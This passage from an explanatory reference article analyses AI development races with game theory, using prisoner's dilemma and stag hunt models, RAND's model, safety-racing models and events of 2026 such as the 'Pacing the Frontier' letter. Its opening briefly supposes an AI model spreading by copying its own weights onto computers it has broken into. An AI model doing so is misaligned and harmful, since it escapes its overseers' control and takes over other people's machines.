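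However, a leaked model, unlike a virus, spreads only if people choose to download it, and they have to pay to run it. A one-terabyte model fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running it at a useful speed takes several data-centre chips, and running thousands of copies at once takes thousands of chips. Computing power therefore limits how much people can do with leaked weights long after it is too late to limit who has them. Cloud companies could refuse to rent chips to known criminals, though someone who needs only a few can probably rent them without attracting attention.

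An AI model would spread more like a pathogen if it could copy its own weights onto computers it had broken into. Even then, it could run only on machines with enough memory and processing power, and owners watching for the extra load could notice it and shut those machines down.

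## Is the race to advanced AI a prisoner's dilemma?

A training halt, a strict safety level or a long review before release slows a developer down, and AI companies often say they can't slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", since AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. A textbook chapter, AI Safety Book's *Game Theory*, also uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain why AI races could continue even if everyone involved thinks they are dangerous. But the same facts also fit the stag hunt, a game in which restraint is much easier to sustain.

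### Two games that differ in one comparison

Both games have two players, and each player either cooperates or defects. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player ranks the four possible outcomes in this order, from best to worst:

I defect alone > we both cooperate > we both defect > I cooperate alone

In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, or "defecting", whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both suspects would be better off if they both stayed silent.

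In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits goes hungry. The order is now:

we both cooperate > I defect alone ≥ we both defect > I cooperate alone

In a stag hunt, unlike a prisoner's dilemma, each player prefers mutual cooperation to defecting while the other cooperates. A hunter who trusts the other to stay has no reason to leave, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither hunter wants to wait for the stag alone.

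An executive who says "we would slow down if the others did, but we can't do it alone" could be in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In both games, the players prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and solitary restraint is the worst outcome. Telling them apart requires knowing what the company would do if it were certain that the others had slowed down. It would slow down too in a stag hunt but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma.

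### RAND's model of two countries

In a report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out when each game arises. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for people on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a cautious pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

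The winner gets a payoff of *A*, and the loser gets *B* from adopting the technology later. If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both also lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

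When both are cautious, each can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from accelerating against a cautious rival:

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this is positive and a stag hunt if it is negative. If its rival accelerates, a country incurs *c* whatever it does, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating too.

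Abraham and colleagues give no numbers. For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, the dividing line is 0.2 × 60 = 12.

| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff | With *c* = 8 | With *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 74 | 62 |
| It is cautious alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 50 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 62 | 50 |

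With a cost of 8, each country does better by accelerating, whether the other is cautious (74 instead of 70) or accelerates (62 instead of 50). Both therefore end up with 62, when they could have had 70 by both being cautious. With a cost of 20, a country does better by being cautious if it expects the other to be cautious (70 instead of 62), but by accelerating if it expects the other to accelerate (50 instead of 38).

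Even with the cost *c* still at 8, the game would also become a stag hunt if a lone cautious country's chance of winning rose above about 37%, or if the loser's payoff rose above 60, for example because the winner had promised to share the benefits. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about developing it first. A country with that aim would see a smaller gap between *A* and *B*, and so have less temptation to race.

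A stag hunt doesn't guarantee restraint either. With a cost of 20, a cautious country gains 8 compared with accelerating if its rival is also cautious, and loses 12 if the rival accelerates. Caution has the higher expected payoff only if the country thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be cautious. For a cost of *c*, this threshold is 12/*c*, so it falls to 20% when the cost is 60.

### If only a reckless winner causes the disaster

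In RAND's model, both countries suffer the harm *c* whenever either one accelerates, even if the cautious country wins. This assumption is reasonable if the harm is a war provoked by the race itself, but less so if it is a misaligned AGI, because a cautious winner would be less likely to build one.

In a variation calculated for this reference, not by RAND, the numbers stay the same, but both countries lose *c* only if an accelerating country wins. A country that accelerates alone wins 70% of the time, so its expected payoff is 82 − 0.7*c*, and its cautious rival's is 58 − 0.7*c*. If both accelerate, an accelerating country is certain to win, and each country's expected payoff is 70 − *c*.

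The game now becomes a stag hunt at a cost of about 17, where 82 − 0.7*c* drops below 70. This is a higher threshold than in RAND's version because a lone accelerator avoids the cost 30% of the time. Above a cost of 40, however, caution is best whatever the rival does. At a cost of 50, a country facing an accelerating rival can expect 23 if it is cautious and 20 if it accelerates. Caution keeps a 30% chance that the race will end safely, which is worth more than the better odds of winning that come with accelerating.

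Whether a country would hold back alone depends on the type of danger as well as its size. If the race itself harms everyone, a cautious country gains nothing by holding back alone, however large the harm. But a sufficiently frightened country might hold back even while its rival races if the harm comes from a badly made AGI.

### Repeated play and the finish line

Countries can change pace as a race goes on, and repetition can make cooperation possible in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each player can threaten to defect forever if the other defects once, a strategy called a grim trigger. The threat works if the players care enough about later rounds and don't know which round will be the last. If they do know, both defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterward. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

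Nobody knows when an AGI race will end, which helps cooperation, but AGI is both the end of the race and the prize. Abraham and colleagues therefore give AGI a fixed chance of arriving in each round, after which the game is over and nobody can retaliate.

This example uses the numbers above, with a cost of 8, and ignores any income before AGI arrives. If one country secretly accelerates and AGI arrives in that round, the cheat can expect 74, which is 4 more than from continued cooperation. If AGI does not arrive, the rival notices and both accelerate until the end, so the cheat can expect 62, which is 8 less than from cooperation. On average, cheating loses 6.8 when the chance of arrival is 10% per round and gains 1.6 when the chance is 80%. The threat of punishment stops working once AGI is more than two-thirds likely to arrive before the punishment begins, so it is weakest when the players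 believe AGI is close.

Slow detection has the same effect. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in each round. A side that cheats should expect to lose if its rival notices after one round. But if the rival needs four rounds to notice, there is a 76% chance that AGI arrives first, so cheating is the better strategy.

Income earned during the race can weaken the incentive to accelerate. If a cautious developer earns more in the meantime, perhaps because customers trust its products, it would lose that extra income by accelerating. Abraham and colleagues also analyse countries that choose one pace for the whole race. In the example, when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving per round, a cautious country has to earn only about 0.44 more per round than a country accelerating alone to remove the temptation to accelerate. With a 50% chance, it has to earn 4 more.

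### What inspection can and cannot do

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, distinguish verification from commitment. A commitment changes a player's payoffs, as when a government that breaks a public promise loses credibility. Verification lets each side see what the other is doing without changing the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival, so they put their hopes in verification.

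Verification may be enough in a stag hunt, because it can raise each side's confidence above the required level. It is not enough by itself in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country that has inspected its rival and found it cautious still gains 4 by accelerating. The inspectors' findings therefore have to trigger a later punishment or a penalty larger than 4.

Inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a country is complying with an arms control treaty may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research attributing the rarity of such treaties to this trade-off. They expect the trade-off to be mild for superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance on nearly all mental tasks), because they think a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy.

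That expectation now looks mistaken. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its commercial model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, according to Axios, so the same systems serve customers and help to build their successors. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that, from outside, a data centre training its successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. It contrasts this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. For AI, verification would probably have to happen inside the companies.

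### The case that the race is a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to build superintelligence make racing a bad idea. They accept these assumptions, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and care above all about survival. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack or sabotage the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge enough power to end democracy at home. If these dangers are serious, each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

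They also show how easily trust can fail. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will take the 10% risk. A rational government may therefore risk human survival, and inspectors could change its mind by lowering its estimate of China's chance to below 10%.

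Restraint is stable only if disaster is likely enough. Suppose whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it with probability *d*. A country values a safe victory at *W*, disaster at −*D*, and a world in which nobody builds at 0. If its rival has stopped, building is worth (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD*, which is negative once *d* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). At that threshold, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 50% if disaster is only as bad as victory is good.

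The harm of losing to a rival does not appear in this formula, because a rival that has stopped cannot win, but it does affect how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20%, victory is worth 1 and disaster −9, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If losing without a disaster is worth −1, a country should hold back when it is more than 44% confident that its rival will. If losing is as bad as disaster, the threshold rises to 80%. Warnings about a Chinese victory therefore don't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but they can make the race just as hard to stop.

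Katzke and Futerman's argument depends heavily on their assumption about motives. A state that wants only security gains little from beating a rival that has already stopped, so its *W* is close to zero and even a small risk makes restraint stable. A government that wants dominance, or a company that wants more market share, has a higher *W* and may well be in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), finds that the answer depends on how harmful a catastrophe would be. It assumes that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a state that pauses and wins has none. It measures the harm in multiples of the value of a safe victory. For two equal rivals who are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, in a winner-takes-all contest, its formulas imply that the race becomes a stag hunt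 when the harm reaches about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. If the loser keeps 30% of the value, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

Unequal rivals can produce a situation that neither classic game describes, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because recklessness is its best chance of overtaking. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both move at the same pace, this happens at costs between about 1 and 3.7.

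### Leaders act on the payoffs they perceive

These models show what a well-informed player should do. But leaders act on their beliefs about the costs, as Roussel and colleagues say, and those beliefs may be wrong or differ between leaders. Suppose, in RAND's example, that one country puts the shared cost at 20 and the other puts it at 8. The second accelerates whatever the first does. The first expects this and accelerates too, because that gives it 50 rather than 38. Both race, although the first would have preferred to be cautious if the second were.

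Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived harm is rising. They cite expert warnings, a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and the AI safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. Polls and institutes are indirect evidence, because only a few heads of government and company executives would have to agree to a pause.

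Those governments' statements in September 2026 were less encouraging. According to The New Indian Express, President Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that nothing else would matter if China took the lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run Global Times described an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve Washington's dominance. Taken literally, such statements describe a very large gap between winning and losing. They may also be bargaining, since a leader who privately feared losing control could still avoid looking eager for a deal. Even a bluff can do harm, because a rival that believes it becomes less confident that the other side will show restraint.

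### Reading the events of 2026

The players in RAND's model are countries. A company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so its own *c* is lower than society's and a prisoner's dilemma is more likely. But an agreement would be easier to enforce among American companies, because they share a government that could punish any of them for breaking it, while no authority stands above the United States and China.

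#### Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. This doesn't prove that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a company that expects its rivals to accelerate does better by accelerating too. In the example it gains 12 each time, from 50 to 62 with the lower cost and from 38 to 50 with the higher one. The decision is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic expected its rivals to do than of what it would do if they stopped. It is also some evidence against the possibility that Anthropic thought the danger great enough to justify caution whatever others did.

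A conditional pledge ("we will pause if you do") avoids the worst outcome for the company that makes it. If rivals believe the pledge, they must choose between joint caution and a joint race, and they prefer joint caution in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the company then does best by keeping its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, it gains by breaking the pledge once the others have stopped, so the pledge has to be binding. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios. The call was consistent with a conditional approach but did not bind Anthropic.

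#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The statement, reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

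The signatories evidently see some value in being able to slow down together, and they doubt that anyone will do it alone. Both attitudes fit either game. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a player would sign a binding agreement that restrained everyone, because joint caution is better than a joint race. The letter leaves open whether companies would comply without enforcement. Mowshowitz notes with approval that its cautious wording lets people with very different estimates of the danger sign it, so we can't infer from the number of signatories how large they think *c* is.

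A rough count that Mowshowitz quotes found 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, about 4% of the three workforces combined. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate than other employees, so the signatories are not a cross-section of their companies. This may matter more than their number, because companies would find senior researchers hard to replace.

#### Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier"

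In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

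The evaluators are a form of verification, and Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for others. That commitment is weak evidence about Anthropic's payoffs, because a company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the commitment and agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing, while Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the full plan.

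Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives a reason to discount the essay. He agrees that commercial racing is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the company in front. In the model, a leader gains more from joint caution than its rivals do, so its support for caution is weaker evidence that the whole industry is in a stag hunt. Altman's agreement is harder to explain this way, since on Karpf's account OpenAI is behind, but Altman gave up little by expressing support.

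The second step also faces a legal obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from working together on safety even when the public would clearly benefit. Competition law is designed to keep companies in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because customers gain when sellers cannot agree to limit competition. An agreement to release more capable models less often could look much like a cartel, which is why Amodei wants government support for it.

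Amodei's approach to China is the least settled part of his position. He wants to slow down and also to widen the American lead through chip controls and better protection against model theft. The New Indian Express reads this as a case of Subversion, and notes that in Roussel and colleagues' model the trailing state stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it loses access to chips. The formulas support this, since a larger lead makes the trailing state harder to persuade. A state evenly matched with its rival joins a pause once the cost exceeds about 1.6, but if the leader would win 90% of the time, the cost has to reach about 3.7 before the trailing state joins.

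But by the same formulas, chip controls could make a pause safer for the leader, even though they make a joint pause less likely. If one of two equal rivals pauses and the other races, the racer wins about 82% of the time. If the racer starts far behind, that falls to about 33%.

Amodei also proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. He compares it to the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody can yet measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the speed limit among the five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November. A law would add a penalty that a voluntary limit lacks, but inspectors would still need to agree on how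 to measure the rate.

#### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September, which is not legally enforceable, covers external auditors and internal controls. A company could comply fully and still develop its models as fast as it liked, so signing the accord is weak evidence that a company wants to slow down, or that it would if others did.

The accord's effect on later choices depends on which game the companies are in. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gains 4 by accelerating when the others are cautious, and an agreement without penalties reduces that gain only by whatever the company would lose in reputation. In a stag hunt, even an unenforceable agreement can help if it gives each company good reason to expect the others to be cautious. The auditors could provide that reason if they reported on the pace of development and rival companies could read their findings.

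## When does a technology race become more dangerous?

Developers that have all decided to race still choose how carefully to work, and the danger depends on how much safety each one gives up to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed a simple model of that choice, and later researchers have changed several of its assumptions.

### The model, step by step

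Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to a rival team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

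Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, enmity is 0.6, and both teams know all this. If A chose a safety level of 0.7, B could win with any level below 0.4. B would then expect almost 0.4 from winning, compared with (1 − 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.28 from letting A win, so A would have to lower its own level to stay ahead. A can stop at 0.5, because B could then win only with a level below 0.2, and it expects (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2 from letting A win. A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

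In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If A's lead were 0.15 instead of 0.3, its safety level would fall to 0.25. If the lead stayed at 0.3 but enmity were 0.3 instead of 0.6, A's safety level would rise to 1, which is total safety.

### Rivals, hostility and knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues then suppose that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With a maximum of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

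| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With a maximum capability of 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3.0% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

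The least intuitive result is that the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would change the outcome. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut safety to improve their chances. When teams also know their rivals' capabilities, those that are close cut safety to get ahead of each other. This extra knowledge can raise or lower the risk, depending on the model's parameters. For example, with a maximum capability of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's.

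Economists have since reached a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. They also find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed.

### If the leader can lose

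In the 2013 model, the team that is ahead always wins, even if its lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption because research involves luck. In their model of two states, a state whose score is higher by *d* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6, and more than 99% if it is 50. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

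Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In an example with enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. Even at the extreme where the leader always wins, the risk in this example is about 49.5% under the 2013 formulas, whether capabilities are public or private. The case for secrecy is therefore weak unless small leads are decisive, and even then the benefit may be negligible.

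Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can backfire. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles, compared with its own 40. But the United States had built more than 1,000 by 1965, so its mistake about Soviet strength can't explain most of the build-up. Openness can also backfire, as it did when the public success of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to hurry its own satellite into orbit four months later.

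Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, whereas in the 2013 model only the winner's can. A state's own precautions then do less to protect the prize, so it gives up less speed for them. If the winner's and loser's safety levels matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, both choose a safety level 45% lower than if only the winner's mattered (unless they were already at the maximum). This version is closer to AI, where a model can do harm before it is released, as the one behind the Hugging Face attack did.

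### Laggards who gamble

The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds the option of waiting. Two states gradually learn more about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. The most powerful version available gives the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a shared disaster. A state that waits until it has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely.

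A close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader, depending on the state that is behind. If that state is only moderately hostile, or its technology is too weak to win, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If it is very hostile and its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning, it gambles on that technology. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Hatz's summary of the paper points to the particular dangers of closely matched competitors but leaves out the case where catching up makes the race safer.

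In the 2013 model from *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a larger lead never makes the race more dangerous when capabilities are public. The results differ because a trailing competitor in Stafford and colleagues' model can deploy at any time and cause the disaster itself, while one in the 2013 model never builds anything if the leader outscores it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this idea modest support. More than 300 participants played in pairs, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it increased that player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

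Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions failed. People played unsafe about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, a rival's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one next. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the effect of position was barely significant in one of the two fullest regressions and not in the other. The risk also fell on one player alone, so the experiment can't show how people treat a disaster that would hit everyone. Language models are a poor substitute for human participants here because they played the same game with more extreme strategies (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026).

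### When safety research raises the risk

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the rival states coordinate on the least dangerous equilibrium. If deploying the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster each time, neither state deploys it before mastering the technology. If the chance is below about 17%, both deploy it whether they are ahead, behind or level. Research that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% therefore makes each deployment safer but the race as a whole more dangerous. Further improvements reduce the total risk because both states are already deploying. Very hostile rivals may deploy even when the chance of disaster is high, so safety research is more likely to make their race safer.

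This effect occurs only if fear of an accident was holding someone back, so it is less relevant to chatbots already on sale than to abilities that companies withhold, such as GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities. A safeguard could increase the danger if it looked good enough to justify a general release but wasn't.

### Fines, rewards and commitments

The Anh Han and colleagues use evolutionary models to study which incentives would make teams choose safety. In these models, teams imitate strategies with higher payoffs, so those strategies spread. The first model, in *To regulate or not* (2019), is a race with a set number of development steps. Safety precautions lower a team's payoff and slow it down, while skipping them risks a disaster that hurts only that team.

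Suppose, as a simplification, that unsafe teams work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and that the only payoff is a prize of 1, which is worth proportionally more if it comes sooner. Two safe teams can expect 0.5 each. Two unsafe teams can expect 0.75 each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so they do better than two safe teams if the risk of disaster is below a third. But an unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 1.5 times its chance of avoiding disaster. A team that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will therefore choose to be unsafe until the risk reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe strategies spread even though everyone would be better off if all teams were safe.

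Incentives can help in that range. At a risk of 60%, unsafe work earns 0.45 on average and safe work 0.25, so a fine for unsafe work or a reward for safe work would have to exceed 0.2. Han and colleagues study both in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020). At a risk of 20%, however, a fine big enough to make every team work safely would leave each with 0.5 instead of 0.6.

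To avoid such over-regulation, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting teams choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. Only signatories that break it face sanctions. In a short race, this gave socially beneficial results in every scenario Han and colleagues considered. The White House accord is also voluntary but has no sanctions.

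The objection to blanket fines depends on the assumption that unsafe teams bear their own losses. This assumption is reasonable when a company has to withdraw its own faulty product. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that customers find out about unsafe work and reject the product, which would punish carelessness without a regulator. But if a disaster would also harm outsiders, a 20% risk is not acceptable just because the two teams benefit overall, and the argument against a general rule is much weaker.

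### A market without one finish line

Most of these models assume one prize and a definite end, and the AI market has had neither so far. Companies release new AI models every few months, and the leaders are close enough that one release can change who is ahead. A company that loses one round can hope to win the next, so it has less reason to cut corners in any single round. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) even denies that competition with China is a race. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that going second can also be an advantage, since firms may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments.

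But many small risks add up. If five companies each released four models a year, and each release had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year would be about 18%.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a finish line. Two firms earn continuing profits that rise with their own capability and fall with their rival's. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and if the more capable firm gets ahead of it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. For example, suppose both firms' profits grow by 5% a year if they race, and safety advances at 60% of racing speed. If both firms keep pace with safety instead, their profits grow by 3% a year. Pacing is better for both if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 2% a year, though each may still be tempted to pull ahead.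 Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, and pacing is the only equilibrium when it is high. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours restraint because it shortens the wait until firms can advance safely. Stafford and colleagues find that it can instead encourage recklessness, by making it less frightening to advance without waiting. Real safety research could have either effect, depending partly on whether developers expect the remaining problems to be solved soon.

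Openness also looks better when firms can respond to each other over time. If a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety levels only once, so they can't use information to detect a breach and respond to it. The model's results on information cover only capabilities, so they don't apply to disclosing precautions. Outside evaluators could check a firm's safety work without revealing to its rivals how close the race is.

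A race could still have a finish line if AI systems began to improve themselves so fast that one lead became permanent. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With illustrative numbers from a published scenario, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a shared limit on the computing power they devote to capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. With these numbers, the contest for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk, and the rest comes from each company ignoring the harm it does to the others. The contest's share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

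Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they published all their capability research immediately. Sharing every discovery would remove the lead a company could gain by hurrying. This finding is compatible with the 2013 warning about information, which concerns learning that a rival is close, and that gives a company a reason to hurry. Gan concedes that real companies publish late and keep some results private.

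### Does safety always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers the score by one unit. But in 2026, carelessness sometimes slowed development, as when OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. An AI model that stays within its instructions is also more useful to customers, so some safety work improves the product.

This can change the outcome a lot. Suppose each unit of safety lowers the score by only half a unit, because the safety work also makes up the other half. In the first example, B would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake A, and A could choose total safety, instead of 0.5, without losing its lead.

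Other precautions still slow development, and money can't always replace time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. In Gan's calibration, making every company use 25% of its computing power for safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk only from 75% to 53.6% if they keep racing. Customers also have little reason to pay for protection against the theft of model weights, or for tests of whether a model hides its abilities. Competition may therefore encourage companies to make their products reliable in everyday use while neglecting the precautions that matter most in a catastrophe.

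## Can rival states deter each other from building superintelligence?

In the race models so far, competitors can speed up, slow down or cut corners, but they can't attack each other. A real state that feared losing could also attack its rival to stop it from winning. Some strategists think the threat of such an attack could keep every state from trying to build superintelligence, much as the threat of retaliation has kept nuclear powers from attacking each other.

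### How nuclear deterrence works

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Striking first would be suicidal, so neither does it. Deterrence of this kind requires three things. Enough of the victim's weapons must survive the first strike, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union put missiles on submarines. The attacker must believe that the victim's leaders would fire them, even though retaliation could no longer save their country. Both sides must also be able to recognise the act that triggers retaliation, which is easy when the act is a nuclear explosion.

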